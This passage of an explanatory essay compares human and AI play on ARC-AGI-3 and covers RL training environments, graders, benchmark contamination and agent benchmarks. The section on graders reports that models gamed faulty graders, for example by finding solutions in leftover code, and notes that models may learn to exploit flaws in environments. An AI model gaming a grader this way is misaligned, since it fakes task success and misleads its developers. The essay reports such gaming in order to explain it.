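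In the maze game TU93, one person identified a green spot as the goal before their 14th action but did not reach it until their 23rd.

The researchers checked samples of the annotations by hand. They agreed with 30 out of 30 triggers, 97 out of 100 recognitions and 30 out of 30 labels for the purpose of an action. With samples of only 30, the true error rate could still be almost 10 percent even when the check finds no errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the annotations, was also one of the players, so some of the reasoning it annotated was its own.

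| | People | Models with the three harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules recognised before they first took effect | 4.0% | 7.3% to 11.3%, depending on model and harness |
| Games with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Games with a qualitative description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions that explored without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| … that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
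| … that followed up a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| … that combined these | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Wrong conclusions about a rule | 15, of which 11 corrected | 593, of which 451 corrected |
| Failed attempts at a goal or subgoal | 1,002, with 916 recoveries | 822, with 728 recoveries |
| Slips, such as clicking beside a button | 136, of which 134 corrected | 7, of which 6 corrected |

The human collection contains only finished games, so it can't show how often people fail to understand a game. It probably also overstates how quickly an average person would understand one.

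### What the contrasts are worth

People and models both brought expectations from elsewhere. One person thought an object in the game BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. The models' higher rate of early recognition may mean that they are better at guessing rules from the first screen. It may also reflect how expectations were recorded, since VISTA requires the model to make a prediction before every action, whereas a person may expect something and not mention it.

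An analogy to a familiar game helps only if the player can drop it when it doesn't fit. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 games played by two earlier models, both of which scored below 1 percent on the semi-private set. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about matching a key to an exit, for the brick-breaking game Breakout. The models made similar mistakes across the games and wasted actions testing moves from the game they thought they were playing.

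The most striking difference is in how qualitative their descriptions are. A person playing TU93 described an enemy as following their path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how many moves behind it was. Claude with OPINE-World recorded that a patrolling enemy in the same game moved through rows 16, 22, 28, 34 and 40 and returned after eight moves. The person kept only what the plan required, much as Ho and colleagues' theory of construals would predict.

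Some of this gap, however, comes from the harnesses. Schema and OPINE-World require a program, and "it follows me" is too vague to run as one. VISTA doesn't require a program, but the 14.3 percent figure pools all three harnesses. People also speak loosely, so some players may have known the exact delay without saying it.

People explored with no hypothesis or other purpose in mind more often than models did. In LF52, for instance, one player said they didn't know what some new purple objects were and simply clicked on them. The overall difference in open exploration may be smaller than it looks, because 35.5 percent of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes, and some of those probably included open exploration. If all of them did, the models' total would be 46.2 percent, above the human figure.

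The models drew 593 wrong conclusions, about five per finished game, compared with one in every ten games for people. This doesn't mean the models were worse at learning rules. Liu and colleagues point out that code and notes make beliefs explicit and checkable, while a person can hold a wrong belief silently. Correction rates were similar, at 76 percent for models and 73 percent for people. People seem more willing to leave a question open, or at least to say that it is open. They admitted 79 times that they didn't understand a rule and had no explanation, compared with 29 times for the models. When the goal was unclear, people named at least one possible goal on 36 of 57 occasions, and the models on 79 of 83.

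On average, people recognised a rule 90.8 actions after it first took effect, and models with harnesses did so after 24.4. This comparison is a poor measure of speed because people were told that detailed commentary mattered more than finishing quickly, and because a few very long delays can greatly raise an average.

### Second attempts and brain activity

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case that people and models are alike. They used data from 32 people who had each learned six of twelve unfamiliar grid games in a brain scanner, and had eight open models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families play all twelve. The objects in the games were unnamed coloured squares. People and models had similar distributions of steps before a first win, while a later version of DQN needed far more experience.

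The similarity covers only levels that the players won. People solved 75 percent of levels, and the models solved between 11 and 65 percent. The models also received general hints about grid games and a list of the objects' colours and positions, so they did not have to find the objects in a picture.

People and models differed more after the first win. People took a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their reasoning had included a shorter one. Repeating the route was rarer in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it looks more like a weakness of small models than a lasting difference from people.

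The team also gave the models the game states that people had seen, and used the models' internal activity to predict people's brain scan signals. In visual areas of the brain, the predictions of the best models correlated with the signals at about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the best reinforcement learning agent. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1 percent of the variation, though brain scans are noisy and studies of people listening to stories report similar values. The correlations hardly changed when the team removed the hints or 90 percent of the history. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the models encode the current situation. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the models work out a new rule the way people do.

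### The notation that Astra invented

GPT-6 Astra's notes give a more direct view of how a model can re-encode a game, meaning that it replaces the description it received with one that suits the task. ARC Prize found that Astra made up a compact shorthand as it played:

| Game | Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| s5i5 | `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | level, rotation and the lengths of coloured mechanisms |
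| s5i5 | `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | a plan, in order |
| s5i5 | `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | where to click for each operation |
| wa30 | `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | time, position, what the player is carrying and direction |

These notes describe the situation in s5i5 as a rotation and a few lengths instead of 4,096 coloured cells, and the actions as operations such as extending or turning a part. A player can plan in these terms without checking every cell, just as two counts can replace the board in the domino puzzle. Astra's step was easier, though, because the parts and their lengths are visible on the screen, unlike the colours that solve the domino puzzle.

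Earlier models often noticed the right facts without combining them. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth action that one button turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never concluded that it should turn the container and then dip it to reproduce a target picture. In ka59, it finished the first level in 37 actions with the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the correct rule, and Opus 4.7 never recovered. ARC Prize says Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to compress them at all.

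Astra went further in PRO-LONG, where it could run code. For TU93, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against the screen. Nobody had told it to divide the game into routes, combat and patrols.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. The baseline is a median, so an ordinary finisher beats it about half the time. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten players. Astra would probably have beaten that baseline on fewer than 96.0 percent of levels.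 Still, its large advantage over the median on nearly every level rules out blind search as the explanation.

There is less evidence of what Astra understood in the setup where it played best. With the Provider Adapter, it finished all 25 public games, but Liu and colleagues found evidence that it recognised the rules in only 41.2 percent of cases, because much of its reasoning is hidden. With the Standard harness, it finished 12 games, and they found such evidence for 77.5 percent of the rules. It later lost track of 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised with the Standard harness, compared with 4 of 132 with the adapter. This fits the view that better memory explains much of the difference between the two scores, though a lapse in hidden reasoning would also go unnoticed.

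### Whether this is the human ability

In these games, the best models find the objects, actions and goal for themselves. They therefore meet the standard set by the argument that machines leave this work to people. Astra started with about as much information as the human players, and had to discover that there were parts with adjustable lengths, which clicks adjusted them, and which arrangement ended the level. If its notes are a fair guide to how it plays, Astra formed a problem representation in the full sense. Researchers could test whether the notes reflect its play by changing a length in them and seeing whether Astra's next moves change to match.

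Published opinions differ on how closely the models resemble people. Botos and colleagues regard reasoning models as promising accounts of human learning, because people and models both start with broad knowledge and learn the rules of a particular game by playing it. OpenAI's launch page describes Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", which describes its results but not how it reached them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more reserved and holds that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

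The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls Astra's notation a vindication of this view, but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is and expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

Pachocki's distinction is hard to apply here. A simulated representation fills the role Pachocki reserved for people if it can be corrected and the player can use it to choose where to click and predict the result. Marcus's doubt is more useful because experiments can settle it. Liu and colleagues propose games whose rules contradict familiar expectations, games in which only combinations of parts produce useful effects, and environments too complex for anyone to model exactly.

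That last kind would test the clearest remaining difference, the precision of the models' records. On a grid of 4,096 cells, a model can record an enemy's route row by row. In a crowded street it would have to settle for "that cyclist is following me" and act on it, as the player in TU93 did. Models might drop their precision out of necessity when it took too much work, or they might depend on it. We can't tell which from small deterministic games.

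## What people still define when models are trained

GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, but OpenAI had already trained it on many problems that people had chosen and set up. Such training has two main stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text. It then practises tasks through reinforcement learning, and each task needs an environment to act in and a grader to score the result.

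### What a model takes from text

For pretraining, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that error. Suppose a story contains "The door was locked, so she looked for the" and the next word is "key". The error is about 3.0 if the network gave "key" a probability of 0.05, and about 0.7 if it gave "key" a probability of 0.5.

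A network can't predict many sentences about keys well without learning something about locks, even though nobody tells it what a key is for. The people who wrote those sentences had already divided the world into doors, keys and people who want to get in, so text supplies objects, typical actions and typical goals together, in human terms. ARC Prize kept words and recognisable pictures out of its games, but a model trained on text about objects that fall, block one another and carry one another still has that knowledge when it plays.

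A network can also learn structure that the text doesn't spell out. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to match a different position, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. But people had already left out everything irrelevant to the game by reducing each move to the name of a square.

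### How people specify a training environment

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments, for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. In the industry's loose terminology, the environment is the set of available actions plus whatever determines their effects, and a task is a prompt plus a grader. One of their examples is a copy of the holiday-rental site Airbnb:

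| Part | What the builders supply |
|---|---|
| Observation | a structured description of the page |
| Actions | clicking on elements and typing into fields |
| Effects of the actions | a simulated website with realistic listings, prices and filters |
| Goal | a prompt asking for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates |
| Reward | a grader that checks the final answer |

These are much the same parts that DQN's designers had to define for Atari. But the goal is now a sentence, so a new task can be made by writing another sentence and its correct answer. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

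A common training method then works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task many times, for example 64.
2. The grader scores each attempt, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary.
4. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive result more likely, and those in attempts with a negative result less likely.

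If two of the 64 attempts succeed, each success gets about 5.6 and each failure about −0.18. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore want the model to solve a new task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent.

The grader can easily reward the wrong thing. Suppose 20 listings on the copied site match the request, but the grader accepts only one. A model that picks a match at random will be right 5 percent of the time, which makes the task look suitably difficult. If the grader checks only the answer, it will reward these lucky guesses. In coding tasks, builders have forgotten to remove later versions of the code, and models have found the solution there. The interviewees consistently said that resistance to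 such tricks was the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

Some tasks have no single correct answer to check against. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a laboratory might buy a copy of PowerPoint to teach a model to make good slides. The seller may hire management consultants and designers to write a list of criteria (a rubric) or to grade sample slides. These experts define "good", and the model learns to meet their definition.

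### Who builds the environments and what they cost

In 2025 this work became an industry. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) describes several suppliers. The start-up Mechanize builds a small number of detailed coding environments. Prime Intellect runs an open collection for smaller developers. Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now build environments too. AI laboratories also make their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

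Some training environments are invented workplaces. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which summarises a report in *The Atlantic*, describes Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer that the data company Turing invented, along with its accounts, emails and office disputes. A legal exercise elsewhere in the industry includes more than 100 fictional documents.

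Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |
| A supplier's contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |

The computing used to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 for one training run, or $2,400 if a laboratory uses the task in five runs. Mechanize has an interest in this comparison because it sells expensive tasks, but the calculation shows why a badly made task is a poor bargain even at a low price.

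Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many environments they use, though the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it had generated more than 1,800 for its model V3.2. Budgets give a rough idea of the scale elsewhere. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, or fewer once the cost of the environments is included. Barber and Denain point out that this is much less than laboratories spend on computing; OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected at about $19 billion in 2026.

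The business kept growing in 2026. In February, Scale AI, another data company, said that reinforcement learning was involved in more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). The Information reported, from one unnamed source, that Fleet, which sells copies of programs such as Excel and Salesforce, had increased its annualised revenue from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of training data, including some environments.

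### ARC Prize's claim about knowledge and feedback

In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize claimed that such training lets reasoning models automate any domain they know enough about, provided the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. It inferred that a model's ability to reason is tied to what the model knows, and called this strange because human reasoning is "*not* bound by domain knowledge".

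Even if knowledge and feedback together are enough for success, a model won't necessarily fail without them. The contrast with people is also overstated, as Dubey and colleagues' disguised game and Gick and Holyoak's tumour problem showed.

Laboratories' purchases give some support to a more modest version of the claim. If practice in one program fully prepared a model for the next, laboratories would have less reason to buy separate copies of Excel, Slack and Salesforce. Chetan Rane, who leads Scale AI's work on environments, told Kantrowitz that some generalization happens but that "there are fundamental limitations". His company earns money from those limitations, though, and customers may also be paying to make a model more reliable in a program it can already use. Similarly, one interviewee told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but the skills carry over less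 well to other work.

If the claim is true, models should score very low on unfamiliar games, as they did when ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize later measured a score of 62.7 percent for Astra with the Standard harness. If Astra had little training on anything similar, that score refutes the claim. If OpenAI had meanwhile trained it on many such games, the score is consistent with the claim, because players can see exactly when a level is complete, which is the feedback ARC Prize had in mind. Deciding between these explanations requires information about Astra's training.

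Marcus suspects that Astra, like other recent models, performs best in domains where answers can be verified. Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games would not count against that suspicion, even if the games were entirely new to it, because nothing in them is a matter of judgment.

### Whether models trained on similar tests

Models have trained on the earlier ARC puzzles. In December 2024, ARC Prize disclosed that the version of OpenAI's o3 it had tested on ARC-AGI-1 had trained on three-quarters of the public training set. This was allowed, since the set exists for training, but o3 had already seen the puzzle format before the test. The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition went further and generated additional puzzles to train on.

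ARC Prize believes that the training of leading models has covered both older benchmarks densely, whether by accident or on purpose, and describes a simple way to do it:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the style of the benchmark.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The model trains on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle can produce millions of puzzles, so a private test puzzle can be new and still closely resemble many puzzles in the training data. The model then has less to work out for itself.

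ARC Prize's evidence comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. But in its reasoning it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI's displays use for those digits. Assigning two of the ten colours to these digits at random would get both right about once in 90 attempts, so a coincidence is unlikely and the model evidently recognised the format.

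Knowing the colour code shows that the model is familiar with ARC-AGI, but not how it became familiar. The code appears in public software and in discussions of the puzzles, so the model could have learned it in pretraining without practising on any generated puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help anyone find the rule in a new puzzle. ARC Prize's broader suspicion that there was mass practice, deliberate or accidental, is plausible, but knowledge of the colour code can't establish it.

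There is less evidence about ARC-AGI-3, and it appears not to be publicly known whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. OpenAI could have done so, since 25 games are public and such simple games can run very fast. ARC Prize required its own game engine to reach 1,000 frames a second. It is unlikely that Astra had only learned the public games, because it scored nearly perfectly on the semi-private ones, which are very different. But a model trained on thousands of varied puzzle games could still have picked up useful habits, such as testing each button once and treating a bar at the edge of the screen as a possible move counter.

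ARC Prize treats such practice as a form of overfitting, in which a system succeeds only on the material it has prepared for. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July, Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format for the same reason, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. Outsiders can check the code of a published harness for such knowledge, but they can't inspect the training data of a commercial model. The most direct test would be to train the same model again without puzzle games and compare the scores, which only the developer could do, at great expense.

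### Language models as designers

If people's part in training is to define problems, a machine could take over that part too. Language models had written reward functions since Eureka in 2023, and *DeLF* (Afshar and Li, 2024) had GPT-4 design observations and actions. *DeLF* calls an observation design sufficient if an agent can learn the task with it, provided everything else is well designed. It calls the design necessary if removing anything from it would make the task impossible to learn. An agent that recommends products, for example, needs the customer's purchase history, so the latest decision alone is not sufficient. GPT-4 included the history on its first attempt.

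In Afshar and Li's study, the user described each of four small environments in 48 to 135 tokens, and GPT-4 proposed a design and then wrote the code. The code ran after two to ten rounds of correction and debugging. One correction was to a badly designed action for the recommender. Afshar and Li also renamed a simulated swimmer so that GPT-4 would be less likely to copy the well-known original. They measured how much effort it took to get the code running, so we can't tell from their results how well an agent would learn with it.

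Wei, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Agent²*, did test this. Their system receives a description of the task and the environment's code, and a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, redesigns the learning problem:

1. It writes a function that transforms the observations, another that translates the agent's choices into the environment's actions, and a third that calculates the reward.
2. The system checks that the functions run, and returns any error to the language model for repair.
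3. It trains an agent and sends the language model a summary of how the training went.
4. The language model revises the functions, and the system keeps the best version.
5. In a second stage, the language model chooses and adjusts the learning algorithm, the network and their settings.

Wei and colleagues compared the results with two libraries of standard learning programs, XuanCe and Tianshou, among others. These are some of the scores for simulated robots, with the learning algorithm in brackets:

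| Robot | XuanCe | Tianshou | Agent² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged (TD3) | 4,823 | 5,116 | 5,981 |
| Four-legged (SAC) | 3,500 | 5,850 | 4,372 |
| Humanoid (TD3) | 548 | 5,190 | 5,426 |
| One-legged (PPO) | 3,450 | 2,609 | 3,445 |
| Two-legged (SAC) | 4,731 | 5,007 | 4,805 |

In the paper's table, Agent² scored 25 percent less than Tianshou on the four-legged robot with SAC, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it beats manual designs on all tasks. The largest improvement in the abstract, 55 percent, is for the same robot with TD3 and is measured from a baseline of 3,854. Measured from XuanCe's published score of 4,823, the improvement is 24 percent. The large gain on the humanoid is mostly due to an unsuitable default setting in XuanCe.

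Redesigning the observations, actions and reward helped in 83 percent of the cases that Wei and colleagues counted, before any change to the algorithm. The complete Agent² system raised the share of wins from 77 to 94 percent in one StarCraft battle, and from 17 to 23 percent in a harder one. Agent² could revise its work several times and keep the best result, and it was compared with default designs and settings. This is good evidence that a language model can improve on a default, but a comparison with an expert who had the same number of attempts would be fairer. A person still wrote the task description and the environment, and the language model read the environment's code, so it didn't have to discover how the environment works.

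### Systems that generate the problems

Other systems invent the tasks as well. In 2020, Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained one network to build mazes and two others to solve them. The builder's reward was the difference between the two solvers' scores. It earned nothing for impossible mazes, which both solvers failed, or for easy ones, which both solved, so the reward favored mazes that were hard for one solver but within reach of the other. After training on these mazes, the weaker solver did better on unfamiliar mazes designed by people than agents trained on random mazes did.

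Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues presented in 2025, applies a similar idea to language models. One model both sets and solves small programming problems, such as predicting what a program will output or finding an input that produces a given output. Running the program shows whether the answer is correct. The model receives a reward of 1 − s for setting a problem that it solves in a fraction s of its attempts, or no reward if s is 0. A model trained this way did slightly better, on average across coding and mathematics tests, than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people.

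This is the clearest case of generated problems matching human ones, and it comes from a domain where a computer can check every answer. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three types of problem and the reward formula, and they started from a model that had already learned to program from human code.

DeepSeek's 1,800 environments cover more everyday work, such as planning a trip on a budget. An agent fills a database, writes the tools for using it, and then proposes a task with a solution and a program that checks solutions. It then gradually makes the task harder. Training on these tasks alone improved an early version of the model on tests with other tools, whereas training only on coding and web search did not. DeepSeek didn't compare its environments with equivalent ones made by people, so it's unclear which are better.

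ChinaTalk expects human-made environments to lose value as models improve, until a laboratory might as well have Astra build an environment for making slides. The obstacle is the quality of the environments that models build. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many people have a language model copy a website and get something too buggy to be useful. A model that learns in a faulty copy may learn to exploit the faults, and a person or another program has to notice when it does.

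### The comparison with school

Edwin Chen, the head of Surge, says these training methods "mirror how humans learn", according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. School does resemble them in that teachers choose the problems, arrange them from easy to hard and mark the answers, and pupils learn concepts that other people worked out. Pupils can also get good marks without understanding the subject. Roitblat cites a figure from the College Board, which runs the American SAT exam, that 20 hours of practice raises a score by 115 points. The people who played the ARC-AGI-3 games in testing had years of schooling behind them, although none of it concerned those games. So a model's training on problems that other people set is no reason to deny that it formed its own representation of a new game.

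The comparison with teaching fails because a model practises each task far more than a teacher could ask of a pupil. Under Mechanize's assumptions, 64 attempts at one task produce 32 million tokens, or roughly 24 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,600 hours, most of a working year, to read them.

Pupils also learn more from each mistake. In the training method described above, a score shows how an attempt compared with the others but not which step went wrong, while a teacher can point to the step and explain it. A pupil can ask why an answer is wrong or object that the question is unclear. A model in training can reason about a badly written task, but if the grader contains an error, training rewards the answers that the grader wrongly scores well.

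People learn much of what they know about objects and actions in early childhood, without lessons. The nearest equivalent for a model is pretraining, in which it learns from what adults have written about objects rather than by handling them.

People also keep learning after they leave school. An office worker whose company changes its spreadsheet program finds the new menus, asks a colleague for help and remembers the answer the next week. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. The model can learn a program's quirks while it works and, if its harness allows, keep them in notes. But to build the skill into its weights, its developer has to train it again, usually with another environment and grader.

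## Software, robots and research

Every ARC-AGI-3 game changes only when the player acts, responds the same way each time and has a fixed goal. A shuffled deck of cards can give a different result each time, a rolling ball keeps moving whether or not the player acts, and an open research question has no set end point. Recent tests have given models tasks of each kind, and people did much more of the work for them in some tests than in others.

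### Hidden states and chance

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. In 17 of them, the same action in the same situation can have different results. Many also keep information, such as a timer, off the screen. In an example from the paper, the player moves a probe to search for buried treasure, and a bar shows the distance to the nearest treasure with a random error.

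Each test has two phases. In the first, the player explores the world for as long as they like, with no goal or reward, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. They know what type of question will follow, but not the question itself. The second phase poses one of three types of question:

- *Prediction.* The player watches a sequence in which part of the picture is covered, and picks the missing part from six options.
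- *Change detection.* One of the world's rules changes during play, and the player has to say when.
- *Planning.* The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the models, with 39.9 percent overall, 55.8 percent on planning, 44.2 percent on prediction and 19.8 percent on change detection. OpenAI's o3 came next with 27.5 percent overall. Humans scored 90.2 percent.

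That human score is higher than a typical participant's. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of attempts at each problem because some people who take part in online studies make little effort. The 517 participants together made 20 attempts at each problem, so about five successes are enough for full marks on a problem with a right and a wrong answer. Each model had only one attempt per problem.

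The models' scores are also less impressive than they look. Random guessing would get 17 percent on prediction. On change detection, answering too early earns nothing. A late answer gradually loses credit, but under the paper's formula it never earns less than about 0.2. An agent that always answered far too late would therefore have scored about as well on change detection as Opus 4.6.

People did equally well in worlds with and without chance, and the models did better in worlds with it, so chance alone doesn't explain the models' difficulties. One reason may be that the benchmark avoids the hardest part of dealing with chance. In change detection, the new behaviour has to be something the old rules made impossible, so a player never has to judge whether an unlikely event was just a coincidence.

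Chance can still mislead a model while it explores. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the right key and then the up key, and a blue cell moved left both times. The model wrote down a rule for each of the four keys, then found that the rules failed at the edge of the grid. It also tried waiting, saw nothing happen and concluded that the cell didn't move by itself. In the test phase, the cell moved without a key press. The model had probably mistaken random moves for the results of its key presses.

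People reset every world at least once, and after a reset they tended to repeat much of what they had just done. This works as an experiment, because a player who starts from the same state and changes one move can see what difference that move makes. Resetting also returns a hidden timer to a known value. On a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the moves after a reset matched those before it, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset at all in 31 of the 43 worlds.

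Poor exploration explains only part of the gap between people and models. While exploring, people triggered 92.5 percent of the rules in a world's program at least once. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5 percent but often failed to use what it had seen, and its overall score was 25.6 percent. Even a program that had the exact rules of every world scored below people on all three types of question. Schema's harness checks that a model's program reproduces every observed move, but the model must still work out how to answer questions with a correct program.

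AutumnBench gave the models named controls and presented the grid as a list of colour names. The models had to find out what the controls did and which unseen facts to keep track of. They did not have to infer a goal, because exploration had no goal and the test stated one. Opus 4.6, the newest model tested, had scored 0.50 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so we can't tell from these results whether Astra or Claude Opus 5 would have the same trouble.

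### Commercial games played from the screen

Commercial games have larger worlds than AutumnBench, and their designers made them for human eyes. In 2025 Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet trying and failing to finish *Pokémon Red*. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that the model needed people to supply an overlay so it could make sense of the pixel art, and that it had to work out its character's position again after every move.

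In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished the 2004 game *Pokémon FireRed* using only raw screenshots. The software connecting it to the game provided no maps, navigation aids or game-state data, so the model had to identify walls, doors and characters itself. Earlier Claude models had struggled to do this even with extra tools.

*FireRed* was hardly unfamiliar, though, because people have been writing guides to it for more than twenty years. A model that has learned from them may know where to go next without working it out from the screen. *The Brave Wanderer*, a blog post, describes a stricter test with a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026, for which the model has learned no guide. The player joins the villains and starts in a building that the hero of *FireRed* raids. The story is new but the controls and battles are familiar, so such a game tests whether a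 model can find its way, not whether it can learn a new kind of game.

*Slay the Spire 2* came out in March 2026, so models trained before then could not have read a guide to it. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, an account of an attempt from that month, explains that the player draws a hand of cards, spends a limited supply of energy to play them, and chooses a route along a branching map between fights. Chance determines which cards the player draws, whereas no ARC-AGI-3 game involves chance. But the game is a sequel, and its cards have their effects written on them, so a player reads many of the rules instead of discovering them.

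In the original *Slay the Spire*, Anthropic reports that a memory kept in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, and that Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Both figures are ratios, so the second could mean 3 percent of games instead of 1 percent. Epoch AI has some independent evidence about memory from a digital version of a campaign game. Only the Fable models benefited significantly when the harness let the conversation grow longer before summarising it.

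People supply the goal in these games. They prompt the model to finish them, and in *FireRed* the characters say where to go and what to fetch. The model contributes mostly by reading the screen and deciding what to remember over thousands of moves.

### Long tasks in desktop software

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests models on complete pieces of office work instead of short tasks in a single program. An agent may have to work from realistic files and use several interdependent applications, some of them specialised. The benchmark checks the final state of the computer in detail. It has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a system for such work.

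The benchmark has two scores that are easy to confuse. Binary accuracy counts a task only if every part is right, while partial accuracy gives credit for each correct part. Suppose every task has ten independent checks and an agent passes each of them 85 percent of the time. Its partial score will be 85 percent, but it will complete only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent, of the tasks.

In June 2026, the reported rate of full completion was 20.6 percent. In September, OpenAI published these partial scores:

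| Model | Partial score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% |

The scores of about 21 and 73 percent, reported three months apart, are not directly comparable because the September figures come from a later version of the benchmark, cover only the tasks that work without internet access, and count partly finished work. OpenAI also notes that Anthropic had reported scores for another model, Fable 5.1, using modified tasks and grading, so even partial scores are comparable only when the conditions match. The time per task is a clearer sign of progress. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75.

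A user who needs a report or a corrected spreadsheet cares mainly about full completion, because finding the one wrong figure in a nearly finished document can take as long as doing the work. Partial scores are more useful to researchers, who can use them to see whether an agent failed at the start or the end.

The agents work from a screen designed for people, and most use a mouse and keyboard. *LongHorizon-Harness* makes some tasks easier by adding a command line, which lets the agent inspect files and run scripts without clicking through menus. A written instruction sets the goal. Where a task requires information or permission that the instruction leaves out, a language model plays the user and replies. The agent has to notice that something is missing, and then work out which of the many files and windows matter. OpenAI says Astra had "targeted training for professional environments",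 so these programs may have been more familiar to it than the puzzle games were.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers who were not robotics experts tried to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the four who could use Claude took about half as long as the four who could not. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone, and got stuck connecting to the robot.

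Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. The model had to connect to the robot's camera and to its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write a program for steering the robot, track its path, detect the ball and finally bring the ball back. These are the total times, with Opus 4.7's averaged over three trials:

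| | People without Claude | People with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same, plus one that only the team with Claude finished | not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

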